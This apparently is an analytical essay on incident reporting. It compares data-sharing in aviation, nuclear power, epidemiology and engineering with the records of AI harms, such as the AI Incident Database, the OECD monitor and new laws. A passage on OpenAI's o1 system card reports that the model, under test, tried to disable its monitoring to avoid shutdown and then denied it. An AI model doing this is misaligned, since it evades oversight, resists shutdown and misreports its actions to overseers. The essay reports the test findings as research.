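Engineers in the US Army, Navy and Air Force discovered at joint meetings that they were struggling with problems that another service had solved months before. They were also duplicating one another's tests of parts. In 1958 or 1959 (accounts differ) the three services began exchanging data, and the arrangement became the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program. *Failure Rate Data (FARADA) Program Conducted by the U.S. Naval Ordnance Laboratory* describes a related scheme, run by the Navy's laboratory at Corona, California, in which military and space contractors shared the failure rates of their components.

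Membership of the Government-Industry programme is free, but members must share their data and report how they have used other people's. By 2008 it had about 2,000 member organisations, which had reported $1.9 billion in avoided spending since it began. Even so, its manager wrote in the Defense Standardization Program Journal's *Government-Industry Data Exchange Program* (2008) that it was "always facing a shortage of data". He compared it to a blood bank, where people give without knowing who will need it. A company that reports a faulty part may well save someone else money, but it has to do the paperwork itself and perhaps annoy a supplier, and after fifty years goodwill had evidently not been enough to overcome this.

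### Nuclear event reports

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half the reactor core melted. Engineers had discussed the Ohio incident, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the operators in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then created an independent office to collect and analyse operating experience.

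The nuclear industry already had a voluntary database of component failures. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983), it was inadequate because few utilities took part and the committee that ran it could not provide technical direction. In 1980 the Commission proposed making participation compulsory, but most of the 44 letters it received opposed the idea. The industry's new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations offered to run the database and to check utilities' participation when it audited their plants. The Commission accepted, but warned that it might still make rules if too few utilities took part. It made reports compulsory only for significant events, starting in January 1984.

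The utilities and the Commission argued at length over which events plants had to report. The draft rule covered releases of radioactivity that led staff to evacuate a room. Utilities replied that small spills led to such evacuations fairly often, so the Commission narrowed the rule to releases that significantly hampered safety work, for example by forcing staff to evacuate the main control room. The utilities also objected to reporting every unplanned reactor shutdown. The Institute counted 55 of these in a month and estimated that reporting them all would take 32 person-years of work a year. The Commission disputed the estimate and kept the requirement, because frequent demands on the safety systems are a warning. The 1983 rule gave plants 30 days to report an event and required common codes for the components involved. The Commission extended the deadline to 60 days in 2000, and the rule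 was still in force in July 2026.

*Licensee Event Report System* mentions a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of the draft rule, *Feasibility Study on the Acquisition of Licensee Event Data* (Kato, Hall and colleagues, 1983), which found a "severe lack of a consistent industry-wide operational data base". Kato and colleagues wanted the various databases to use identical definitions of a component, its boundaries and its failure. Otherwise, if one plant counted a pump's motor as part of the pump and another did not, their pumps would appear to fail at different rates. They also thought that utilities should gain something from honest reporting, such as longer intervals between tests for a plant that could prove its equipment reliable. And they suggested an automatic recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder, to reduce reliance on what operators remembered or chose to write down.

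### Near misses in the air

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ridge. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear about it.

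The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national system for such reports in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to the database. The FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, and to waive penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot had filed a report within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have since sent in more than two million reports.

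Fear of punishment is only one reason people stay silent, but the FAA could reduce it with fairly little sacrifice by giving up some penalties for mistakes that it would mostly never have heard about. In return, it got descriptions of how things go wrong, with the pilot's own explanation, which no flight recorder can supply. It could not work out from these reports how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports about a runway may mean that it has become more dangerous or that pilots there have started talking about the scheme.

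### Census, instrument and returned part

Each field had to record cases in which nothing went wrong. Farr needed records of the living, earthquake engineers needed records of the buildings that stood, and ARINC needed records of the tubes still in their sockets. Nobody reports such cases unprompted, so all three fields needed a deliberate programme to collect them. The record-keepers also tended to be independent of the people the records might embarrass. ARINC belonged to the airlines that used the tubes, not to the companies that made them. The nuclear industry's database was an exception, although the regulator kept the right to check it.

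Epidemiologists count harm in whole populations, which requires a census and laws that apply to everybody. This made their system slow to build, but deaths are frequent enough to give useful rates within a year. Earthquake engineers can record shaking only if an instrument is already in place when the ground moves, and they may wait decades for the next strong earthquake in the same city.

Reliability engineers can take a failed part to a laboratory and find out why it failed. They can collect thousands of failures in a couple of years, as ARINC did, without waiting for a new law or an earthquake. But their figures soon go out of date. The failure rates on Cornell's punched cards were of little use once transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

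## What is recorded about harm from AI

No country registers harm from AI the way most countries register deaths. Journalists, courts and a few regulators make individual cases public, and researchers and international organisations collect them. As *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025, so the people who run each collection decide what to include, and their choices differ.

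### The AI Incident Database

McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, when companies were repeating one another's mistakes with AI. Unlike airlines and nuclear plants, they had no shared record of failures to learn from. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, now runs the database.

An entry in the AI Incident Database begins when someone submits a report of an event, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. If the database already covers the event, an editor adds the report to the existing entry, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. For a new entry, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports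 the essentials. The AI must also have helped to cause the harm. The editor judges this by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The source only has to allege these things. Editors do not investigate the claims, which is why many titles contain "reportedly".

These rules leave out a lot that an engineer would want to know. Editors normally exclude failures in testing, errors that nobody relied on, and studies that report a pattern without identifying individual events. They also count a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, required plants to report unplanned reactor shutdowns. The editors can't require reports, so they rely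 on what becomes public, which rarely includes cases where a robot stops itself.

Entries also vary widely in the number of people affected. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1,618. Two cases that each count as one incident show the range. In one, a resident of Indore, India, reportedly lost about $2,000 after an AI-generated voice impersonated a relative. In the other, automated moderation on the messaging service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

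At least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had seen reports of AI-generated videos around its election, so he searched the local press and worked backwards in time. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search improved the record, but it also suggests that similar searches in other small countries might find many more cases. The same batch included a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a sinus operation from 2023, so the dates on which entries appear are weak evidence of when AI does harm.

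In their guide, Atherton and McGregor say they expect the database to over-represent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss harm that happens inside private organisations or as part of routine administration. They tell researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

### The OECD monitor

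The OECD runs an almost automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the groups concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and if these labels differ from the group's label, the monitor uses the most common one. The OECD reports about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another.

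The monitor's total includes warnings about possible harm as well as events that happened. The total was about 19,500 when the OECD listed an entry, dated 1 December 2026, for a commentator's warning that advanced AI could cause global asset prices to collapse. The monitor probably also counts some events more than once, because its software adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A lawsuit that runs for two years could therefore produce several entries, although a later step merges some that look alike.

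According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), the monitor's count rose by almost 50 percent between April and October 2025. Yet the OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. Both can be true if AI news as a whole grew faster than the count, and neither figure is a rate of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which measures what editors find newsworthy and is not a rate of harm either.

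*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* identifies three quantities that a raw count runs together. They can be written as a product:

count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Suppose that over two years chatbot use triples, the chance of harm per use halves, and the share of harms that journalists report doubles. The number of reported harms then triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though each use is safer.

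### A common form

The OECD has also designed a common form that governments could use for reporting AI incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 items from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a register of product recalls. They kept 29, mainly those that appeared in at least three schemes or filled a gap. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection with the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

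The date, the country, and the name and version of the AI system are all optional. The closest the form comes to measuring exposure is an optional question about "breadth of deployment", with answers that range from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors and countries, which are too imprecise for calculating a failure rate. A short form makes people more likely to report, and a member of the public may well not know which version of a model was involved, but a developer would know both the version and how many people were using it.

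Even when an incident is fully described, readers can disagree about how severe it was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database for each of ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was very small and the incident reports were often incomplete, but a field in which two informed people differ this much has trouble with severity, which is half of the definition of risk. Several language models matched the ratings the reviewers finally settled on at least as closely as the reviewers had first matched each other. This is encouraging for automation, though the reviewers' initial agreement was a low standard to match.

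### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the AI application with the best records of both harm and exposure. California requires companies that test them on its roads to report collisions within ten days and total autonomous miles every year, with penalties for not reporting.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, examined how much the AI Incident Database reveals about autonomous vehicles. The group included McGregor, who created the database. They compared monthly counts of 75 incidents in the database, most of them known from the press, with monthly counts of the 793 collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had as many as 22 collisions.

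The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so a straight-line relationship with one accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other (0.123² ≈ 0.015). Slow reporting does not explain the weak correlation, since allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also borrowed an idea from epidemiology and sorted each month into one of six phases, based on the level of incidents and the recent trend. They did this separately for the two series and got the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062. They give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but report results for 85. The 15.3 percent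 figure matches agreement in 13 of 85 months, so one of the dates is probably wrong.

The method made some of this disagreement inevitable. It assigned the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no incidents to a "no evidenced occurrence" phase. California's series could never enter that phase because it had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the two series agreed a third of the time. The two series also cover somewhat different things, since the database includes the whole country and cars with a human supervisor, such as Teslas.

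In October 2023 a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended operations. In California's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, autonomous-vehicle incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the surge of press coverage. Someone who relied on the news might have concluded that the roads had become more dangerous after Cruise suspended operations.

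Abraham and colleagues also combined the database with California's mileage, which gave 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over those four years while the count stayed flat, which they took as a sign that the incidents were due to more driving rather than more danger per mile. This is plausible, but chance could easily have produced the fall (p = 0.274), and the rate divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

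Abraham and colleagues think an expert can still learn something from the database. They excluded Teslas and incidents outside California, read the remaining reports, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023. These events were well known, so readers unfamiliar with the history would provide a fairer test.

Waymo, the largest operator, has a much longer record. It has published analyses covering more than 100 million driverless miles and found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

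The company has an interest in that result, and it chose which human drivers to treat as comparable. That choice is hard even for a neutral analyst, because people do not report every crash to the police and city streets differ from motorways. Federal rules require operators to report crashes, so outsiders can check part of the work, but they have to rely more on the company for the mileage and the comparison. Still, bias seems unlikely to explain a large enough gap. If driverless cars appeared to crash at a fifth of the human rate, the human figure would have to be five times the true rate for the cars to be no safer than people.

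The figures are much less informative about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so 200 million miles of human driving would be expected to result in only two or three deaths, too few for a useful comparison. An injury rate also leaves out other kinds of harm, and press reports can include kinds of failure that nobody thought to put on a reporting form. Atherton lists Waymo cars that reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, drove into closed motorway construction zones, and entered a flooded road in San Antonio.

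### Where there are no miles

Few other uses of AI have a unit of exposure as convenient as the mile. Abraham and colleagues had to construct a measure for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. They added up the "stars" (bookmarks) that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given eight deepfake programs, halving the weight of old stars every two years. They then adjusted 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database for this measure and for public interest in deepfakes, as shown by Google searches.

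The adjusted figure rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months of data, whereas the raw count rose sharply only in 2023. The figures for deepfakes alone are less clear. Between February and September 2025 the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, yet the adjusted figure was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful for a given amount of use or whether the number of stars had simply grown faster than the number of incidents. Stars measure programmers' interest in a tool rather than how many fakes people made with it, and people who use a commercial app leave no stars at all.

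### Why companies and governments share so little

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would also collect incidents and share them. Eight years later, he writes that this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames liability law for the companies' silence. A plaintiff has to establish a harm to win damages, and a frank internal account of what went wrong, written so that engineers can fix it, could help the plaintiff do that. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm.

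Governments have collected and published records of security flaws in software for decades, and nearly everyone agrees that this helps. Records of harm are much harder to introduce because they may help people sue powerful companies. McGregor points to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose authority to publish data on hazardous products is still in dispute.

People disagree about whether reporting increases a company's legal risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that reporting could lead to lawsuits, and that broad requirements might produce a lot of information of little use. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, argued that a company which takes part in shared monitoring and acts on what it learns can show a court that it behaved reasonably. But a company that reported a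 fault and didn't fix it would have documented its own negligence. Aviation reduced this legal risk by having NASA remove names from pilots' reports. There are far fewer leading AI developers than pilots, though, so people might soon identify the company behind an anonymous report of a popular chatbot's failure.

McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks that exploit an AI system, because the institutions exist and the politics are easier. This is a sensible first step, but it may be of limited use. Only 11 of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup belong to his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Security practice also depends on forcing companies to disclose breaches. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when companies need not announce a breach, customers may first hear of it when their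 data appear on the dark web. The main public list of software vulnerabilities records flaws, so engineers can use it to decide what to repair but not to estimate how often people are harmed. McGregor also warns against forcing security methods onto other kinds of incident, so a government that follows his advice may have to build a second system later.

He advises companies to let their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could well make products safer, but people outside the company would know no more than before about how often the products fail.

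### What the law requires

Reporting laws for AI are new and mostly cover the most serious cases. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner after a death. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until December 2027.

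California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The public cannot request the reports, but the state is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. SB 53 does not require AI developers to report anything equivalent to the annual mileage that California collects from companies testing driverless cars.

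McGregor notes that nobody has built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports on a large scale. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would define terms ranging from "vulnerability" to "catastrophe" and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. Perset and colleagues designed the OECD's international form to complement national rules, and it does not itself require anyone to report.

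### What OpenAI has disclosed

Much of what outsiders know about misbehaving AI agents currently comes from what developers choose to disclose. OpenAI publishes "system cards" for its models, which describe the safety tests it has run or commissioned. *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) includes tests of o1 by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The testers gave o1 a goal, along with information indicating that its actions were being monitored and that it would be shut down if it pursued the goal. It tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases, and when the testers questioned it afterwards, it usually denied having done anything.

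OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results that embarrass it. Like pilots' confidential reports, these results show how things can go wrong but not how often they do, because the 5 percent applies only to a situation the testers set up. Nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents carry out for customers in a month, how many failures it notices, or how it chooses which to publish. A competitor that has published nothing may have safer agents or may just not disclose their failures.

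Voluntary disclosure has no deadline, whereas an American nuclear plant has 60 days to report an event. The new AI laws set deadlines, but many failures would not be serious enough for the laws to apply. A data breach with minor effects would probably not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. An agent that disabled its own monitoring in real use might qualify, but only if this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the company would be the first to judge whether it did.

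### Usage logs

AI laboratories could reply that they already have better data than any of the older fields did. When people use a model through its developer's own service, every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can count the uses that went well as well as those that went badly, and can often read what happened before a failure. ARINC had to send people to military bases to label vacuum tubes just to learn how long each had been in its socket.

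This is an advantage, but outsiders see only the summaries that companies choose to publish. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), one of the more informative, estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this comes to about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate has both a numerator and a denominator, which no database built from press reports can provide. But OpenAI decided what counted as a sign and built the software that looked for it, and outside researchers cannot repeat the count.

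The logs are also incomplete. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer has no record of how they use it. Logs also usually omit what happened after the conversation ended. OpenAI's figure does not show how many of those 1.2 million people came to harm, or whether ChatGPT made harm more or less likely. To find out, researchers would have to link conversations with medical or death records, much as John Snow linked cholera deaths to water companies. Snow could go door to door and ask, but researchers studying chatbots would need the developer's cooperation, access to official records, and a way to protect some of the most private conversations people have.

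## Professional bodies and trained practitioners

If outside researchers ever get access to AI companies' data, they will need agreed ways of interpreting it, and somebody will have to judge how well they do so. In the older fields, several kinds of organisation took on this work. A learned society holds meetings and publishes a journal, through which its members develop shared methods and criticise one another's work, but it cannot stop anyone from practising badly. A licensing body decides who may practise, holds practitioners to a duty of care, and can take away the licence of anyone who breaches it. An advisory committee brings together experts from different organisations to advise someone with money or authority, who is free to ignore them. A regulator enforces rules and can inspect and punish. Some societies also offer certificates, which show that the holder has passed an examination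 in the accepted methods, although people without one may usually do the same work.

### Epidemiologists

The Epidemiological Society of London began at a meeting on 30 July 1850. *Origin and Objects of the Epidemiological Society* (1855) gives the founders' reasons. The Registrar-General's records, compiled by William Farr, had revealed "astounding facts" about deaths from epidemic disease. Cholera had killed 50,000 to 60,000 people in the previous two years. Steamships had cut the voyage from the West Indies from six weeks to twelve days, which made it easier for yellow fever to reach Britain. The Society planned to trace the first cases of each new outbreak, send out questionnaires, draw up maps and tables, and find out whether the laws on quarantine and vaccination worked.

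The Epidemiological Society of London was partly a learned society and partly a pressure group. When Parliament considered a bill to make vaccination compulsory, the Society's smallpox committee sent the government a report, and both Houses had it printed. The Society credited its committee with all the considerable amendments that followed, though it was not a neutral judge. It did not train or certify anybody, and people outside medicine could join. *The Epidemiological Society of London* (1855), an article in a public health journal, complains that a few enthusiasts, most of them medical men, did nearly all the work, and that lack of money held back their investigations. The Treasury had refused the Society a grant because it gave none to private associations without a charter.

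University training in epidemiology came much later. In 1919 Wade Hampton Frost, who had investigated epidemics as a medical officer, took charge of a new department at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. *A box, a trough and marbles* (Engelmann, 2021) calls it the world's first dedicated department of epidemiology. Nearly seventy years after the London society's first meeting, Frost still described the field as "provisionally defined". His students learned how infectious disease occurs, how to study it, and how to apply this knowledge in public health administration. They worked through data from past epidemics, and each did fieldwork with the local authorities in Baltimore.

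In the late 1920s Frost and the biostatistician Lowell Reed developed a simple theory of epidemics for their students. Suppose a susceptible person has a probability p of meeting any one infected person during one period. If C people are infected, the chance of avoiding all of them is (1 − p)^C, so the expected number of new cases among S susceptible people is S × (1 − (1 − p)^C). With 100 susceptible people, one case and p = 0.02, the formula gives two new cases in the next period and about four in the one after.

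The formula produces the same curve every time, so Reed and Frost also built a version that included chance. They shook a box of coloured marbles and poured them into a trough in single file. Green marbles stood for susceptible people, red for infected and blue for immune, while white ones kept the others apart. For the next round, they replaced every green marble that touched a red one with a red marble, and the old red marbles with blue ones. Engelmann reproduces three runs that each began with one case among 100 susceptible marbles. One run produced a single case, and the others produced 73 and 84. A student who had seen this would know that an outbreak can die out by chance, so its ending is not enough to show that a quarantine worked.

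Neither man thought the theory worth publishing, and it spread through lectures in the United States and Britain. Frost warned his students that such schemes were "diagrams rather than photographic reproductions". A department can teach this kind of caution along with the method, but someone who finds the formula in a book may miss the warning.

National field training began in 1951, when the CDC set up its Epidemic Intelligence Service, whose officers spend two years investigating outbreaks under supervision. Epidemiologists founded more societies, including the American Epidemiological Society in 1927 and an international club in 1954 that became the International Epidemiological Association. But epidemiologists generally don't need a licence unless they also practise medicine, so a risk science can evidently mature without licensing its practitioners.

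### Earthquake engineers

The Seismological Society of America, founded in 1906, mainly served people who studied earthquakes, while engineers had different questions. In the 1920s, several engineers in Los Angeles used to bring difficult structural problems to R. R. Martel, a professor at Caltech, and he suggested that they meet regularly. *George W. Housner* (Housner and Scott, 1997), an oral history of the Caltech engineer, recounts that about a dozen of them met for lunch for years under the name "Dirty Dozen". Around 1929 they founded the Structural Engineers Association of Southern California. Engineers in San Francisco and Sacramento later formed their own associations, and Housner thought that without these groups structural engineers would have had little or no say in building codes.

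The Earthquake Engineering Research Institute (EERI), which sends teams to inspect earthquake damage, grew out of an advisory committee. After the Second World War, Franklin Ulrich, who ran the US Coast and Geodetic Survey's programme for recording strong shaking, could not persuade his superiors in Washington to pay for more instruments. He recruited a committee of engineers and professors to support his request. They wrote letters for two years without result, then founded EERI to raise money for research themselves. Tubbesing and Anagnos, in *The Earthquake Engineering Research Institute, a Short History*, date the founding to 1948, while Housner and Scott give 1949.

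The founders allowed no more than three of the seven board members to come from any one of professional practice, teaching and research, or government regulation, so no group could outvote the other two. They also refused to do secret research or accept restrictions on publishing results.

For several years the institute did very little. In 1952 it held a conference on earthquakes and the effects of bomb blast, because the organisers doubted that earthquakes alone would attract enough people. About 200 came. The hosts, at the University of California, Los Angeles, had stopped installing instruments in their new engineering building while they organised the conference, so the unfinished instruments recorded nothing when a strong earthquake struck three weeks later. Housner became president for a second time in 1954, when nobody else wanted the job, and stayed for eleven years.

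One of the institute's early successes was a better machine for shaking buildings. Engineers needed to know a building's damping, the loss of energy that makes vibrations die away. They express it as a percentage of the least amount that would prevent any swinging back and forth. With older machines, they ran the motor up to high speed, switched it off and measured the building's movement as the machine slowed through the building's natural frequency. This understated the peak movement and suggested damping of about 15 percent. EERI got money from the state of California for a machine that could hold a steady speed, and engineers at Caltech built it. They found that damping was typically about 5 percent. Under steady shaking at its natural frequency, a building moves roughly 1/(2 × damping) times as far as it would if the same force were applied slowly, so the correction raised this multiple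 from about 3 to 10. The difference is smaller in earthquakes, where shaking is much less regular, but engineers had still been underestimating how far buildings would sway.

EERI was invitation-only until 1973. Housner had argued for years that it should be open, and membership rose from 126 to 721 within five years of the change.

In the United States, state boards license engineers, not EERI. California began licensing civil engineers in 1929, after a dam collapse the year before. A licensed engineer signs and stamps the plans for a structure, so a named person is responsible for them. After suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. But a licence cannot make up for missing knowledge. A conscientious licensed engineer could easily have assumed that the El Centro recording showed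 the strongest shaking possible.

Housner compared his own field with wind engineering, which for a long time had no comparable organisations. He helped to arrange a conference on wind around 1970 that led to a research council, but most of the council's members were academics, and practising engineers took little interest. He thought that better organisation could have greatly improved protection against hurricanes. The comparison suggests that professional organisations matter, but there are other explanations for the engineers' lack of interest. Wind mostly destroyed small houses and trailers, which engineers do not design, so they had less reason to think their methods were failing. Earthquake researchers also had their own programme at the National Science Foundation, while wind researchers did not, and Housner himself said that providing money was all it took to get people's attention.

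### Reliability engineers

Reliability engineers first organised as specialists in quality control, which mainly checks whether a product meets its specification when it leaves the factory. According to ASQ, 253 members of 17 societies founded it in February 1946 as the American Society for Quality Control. It adopted a code of ethics two years later.

Radio engineers formed a separate group, which is now the Reliability Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). It began as the Professional Group on Quality Control of the Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE). The better date for its founding is 1949, from Regulinski's (1984) history of the group's formation, *One score and fifteen years ago*, though IEEE's *Reliability Society* gives the early 1950s. The later date may come from the group's journal, which began in 1952 according to *A History of Editorship of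 the IEEE Transactions on Reliability* (2024). By its fourth issue, in December 1954, the journal had become the *Transactions of the IRE Professional Group on Reliability and Quality Control*. The addition of "Reliability" fits what engineers were learning from vacuum tubes, many of which passed inspection and then failed in hot equipment.

ASQ did not hold examinations for quality engineers until 1968, 22 years after it was founded, and it introduced one for reliability engineers in the 1970s. By then examiners had textbooks, a journal and a large body of failure data to draw on. An examination requires agreement about the right answers, and examiners in 1946 would have had far less to ask about. The certificate is voluntary, and ASQ cannot stop people without one from working as reliability engineers.

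### Bodies for AI risk

Most of the new organisations concerned with AI risk bring people together or publish guidance, and few can certify or discipline anyone. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the closest to a learned society. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that has joined it, a steering committee chaired by the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second a year later, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). The association tries to influence policy as well as promote research. It welcomes people from outside the technical field, much as the Epidemiological Society did, and membership does not show that somebody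 can estimate a risk.

Governments coordinate their own testing bodies through a network founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first guidance the members agreed on, which they completed in July 2026. It advises independent evaluators on how to define what they are testing, get the best performance out of a model, keep logs, and make their results comparable with those of others. A young field needs shared methods like these, but the network cannot make evaluators follow them. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has enforcement powers under the AI Act.

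The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST, the US standards agency, has likewise renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and given it a focus on innovation and adoption. Better measurement would help risk research, but measuring how well a model performs a task does not establish how often it causes harm, and the new names make it easier for institutes to measure only performance.

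Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits of the leading AI companies. AVERI is a think tank, and Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that it was not interested in conducting audits itself, although it plans some pilots. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and he regards the Forum's first standard as an early "bronze standard".

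Nobody yet accredits auditors of the most advanced AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a programme with several grades of certificate and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The paper also describes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

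More general certificates exist. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, has offered one in AI auditing since 2025, mainly to people who already hold an auditing qualification. It can show that they know how to examine a company's controls and records, but not that they can tell whether a model is likely to escape those controls, because researchers have not agreed how to do that. Accrediting people in specific skills, such as running a test so that others can repeat it, seems a safer start than certifying them as experts in AI risk.

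There are also few people to accredit. Kahn reports that not many have the mix of technical and governance knowledge needed to audit AI, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Brundage proposes assembling teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, non-profits and universities. Fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months, provide some training. But AI has no equivalent of the CDC's field service, where people learn by investigating real outbreaks. Trainees would need access to real incidents, and AI companies control most of that access.

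### Working for the maker

Many of the people who assess AI risks work for the companies that create them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Companies do sometimes invite outside evaluators, and *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the leading developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". But Brundage and colleagues point out that access to private information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators who want to be invited back therefore have a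 reason to be lenient.

Early reliability engineers had similar conflicts of interest. Raymond Knight worked for General Electric, which sold vacuum tubes, and the engineers at ARINC worked for the airlines that bought them. Yet they produced failure data that people could trust. The airlines kept their own logs, so General Electric could not have claimed a falsely low failure rate for long. Cornell's laboratory neither made nor used the military's tubes. General Electric also stood to profit from finding out why tubes failed, and they failed so often that a few months of use would expose an optimistic estimate.

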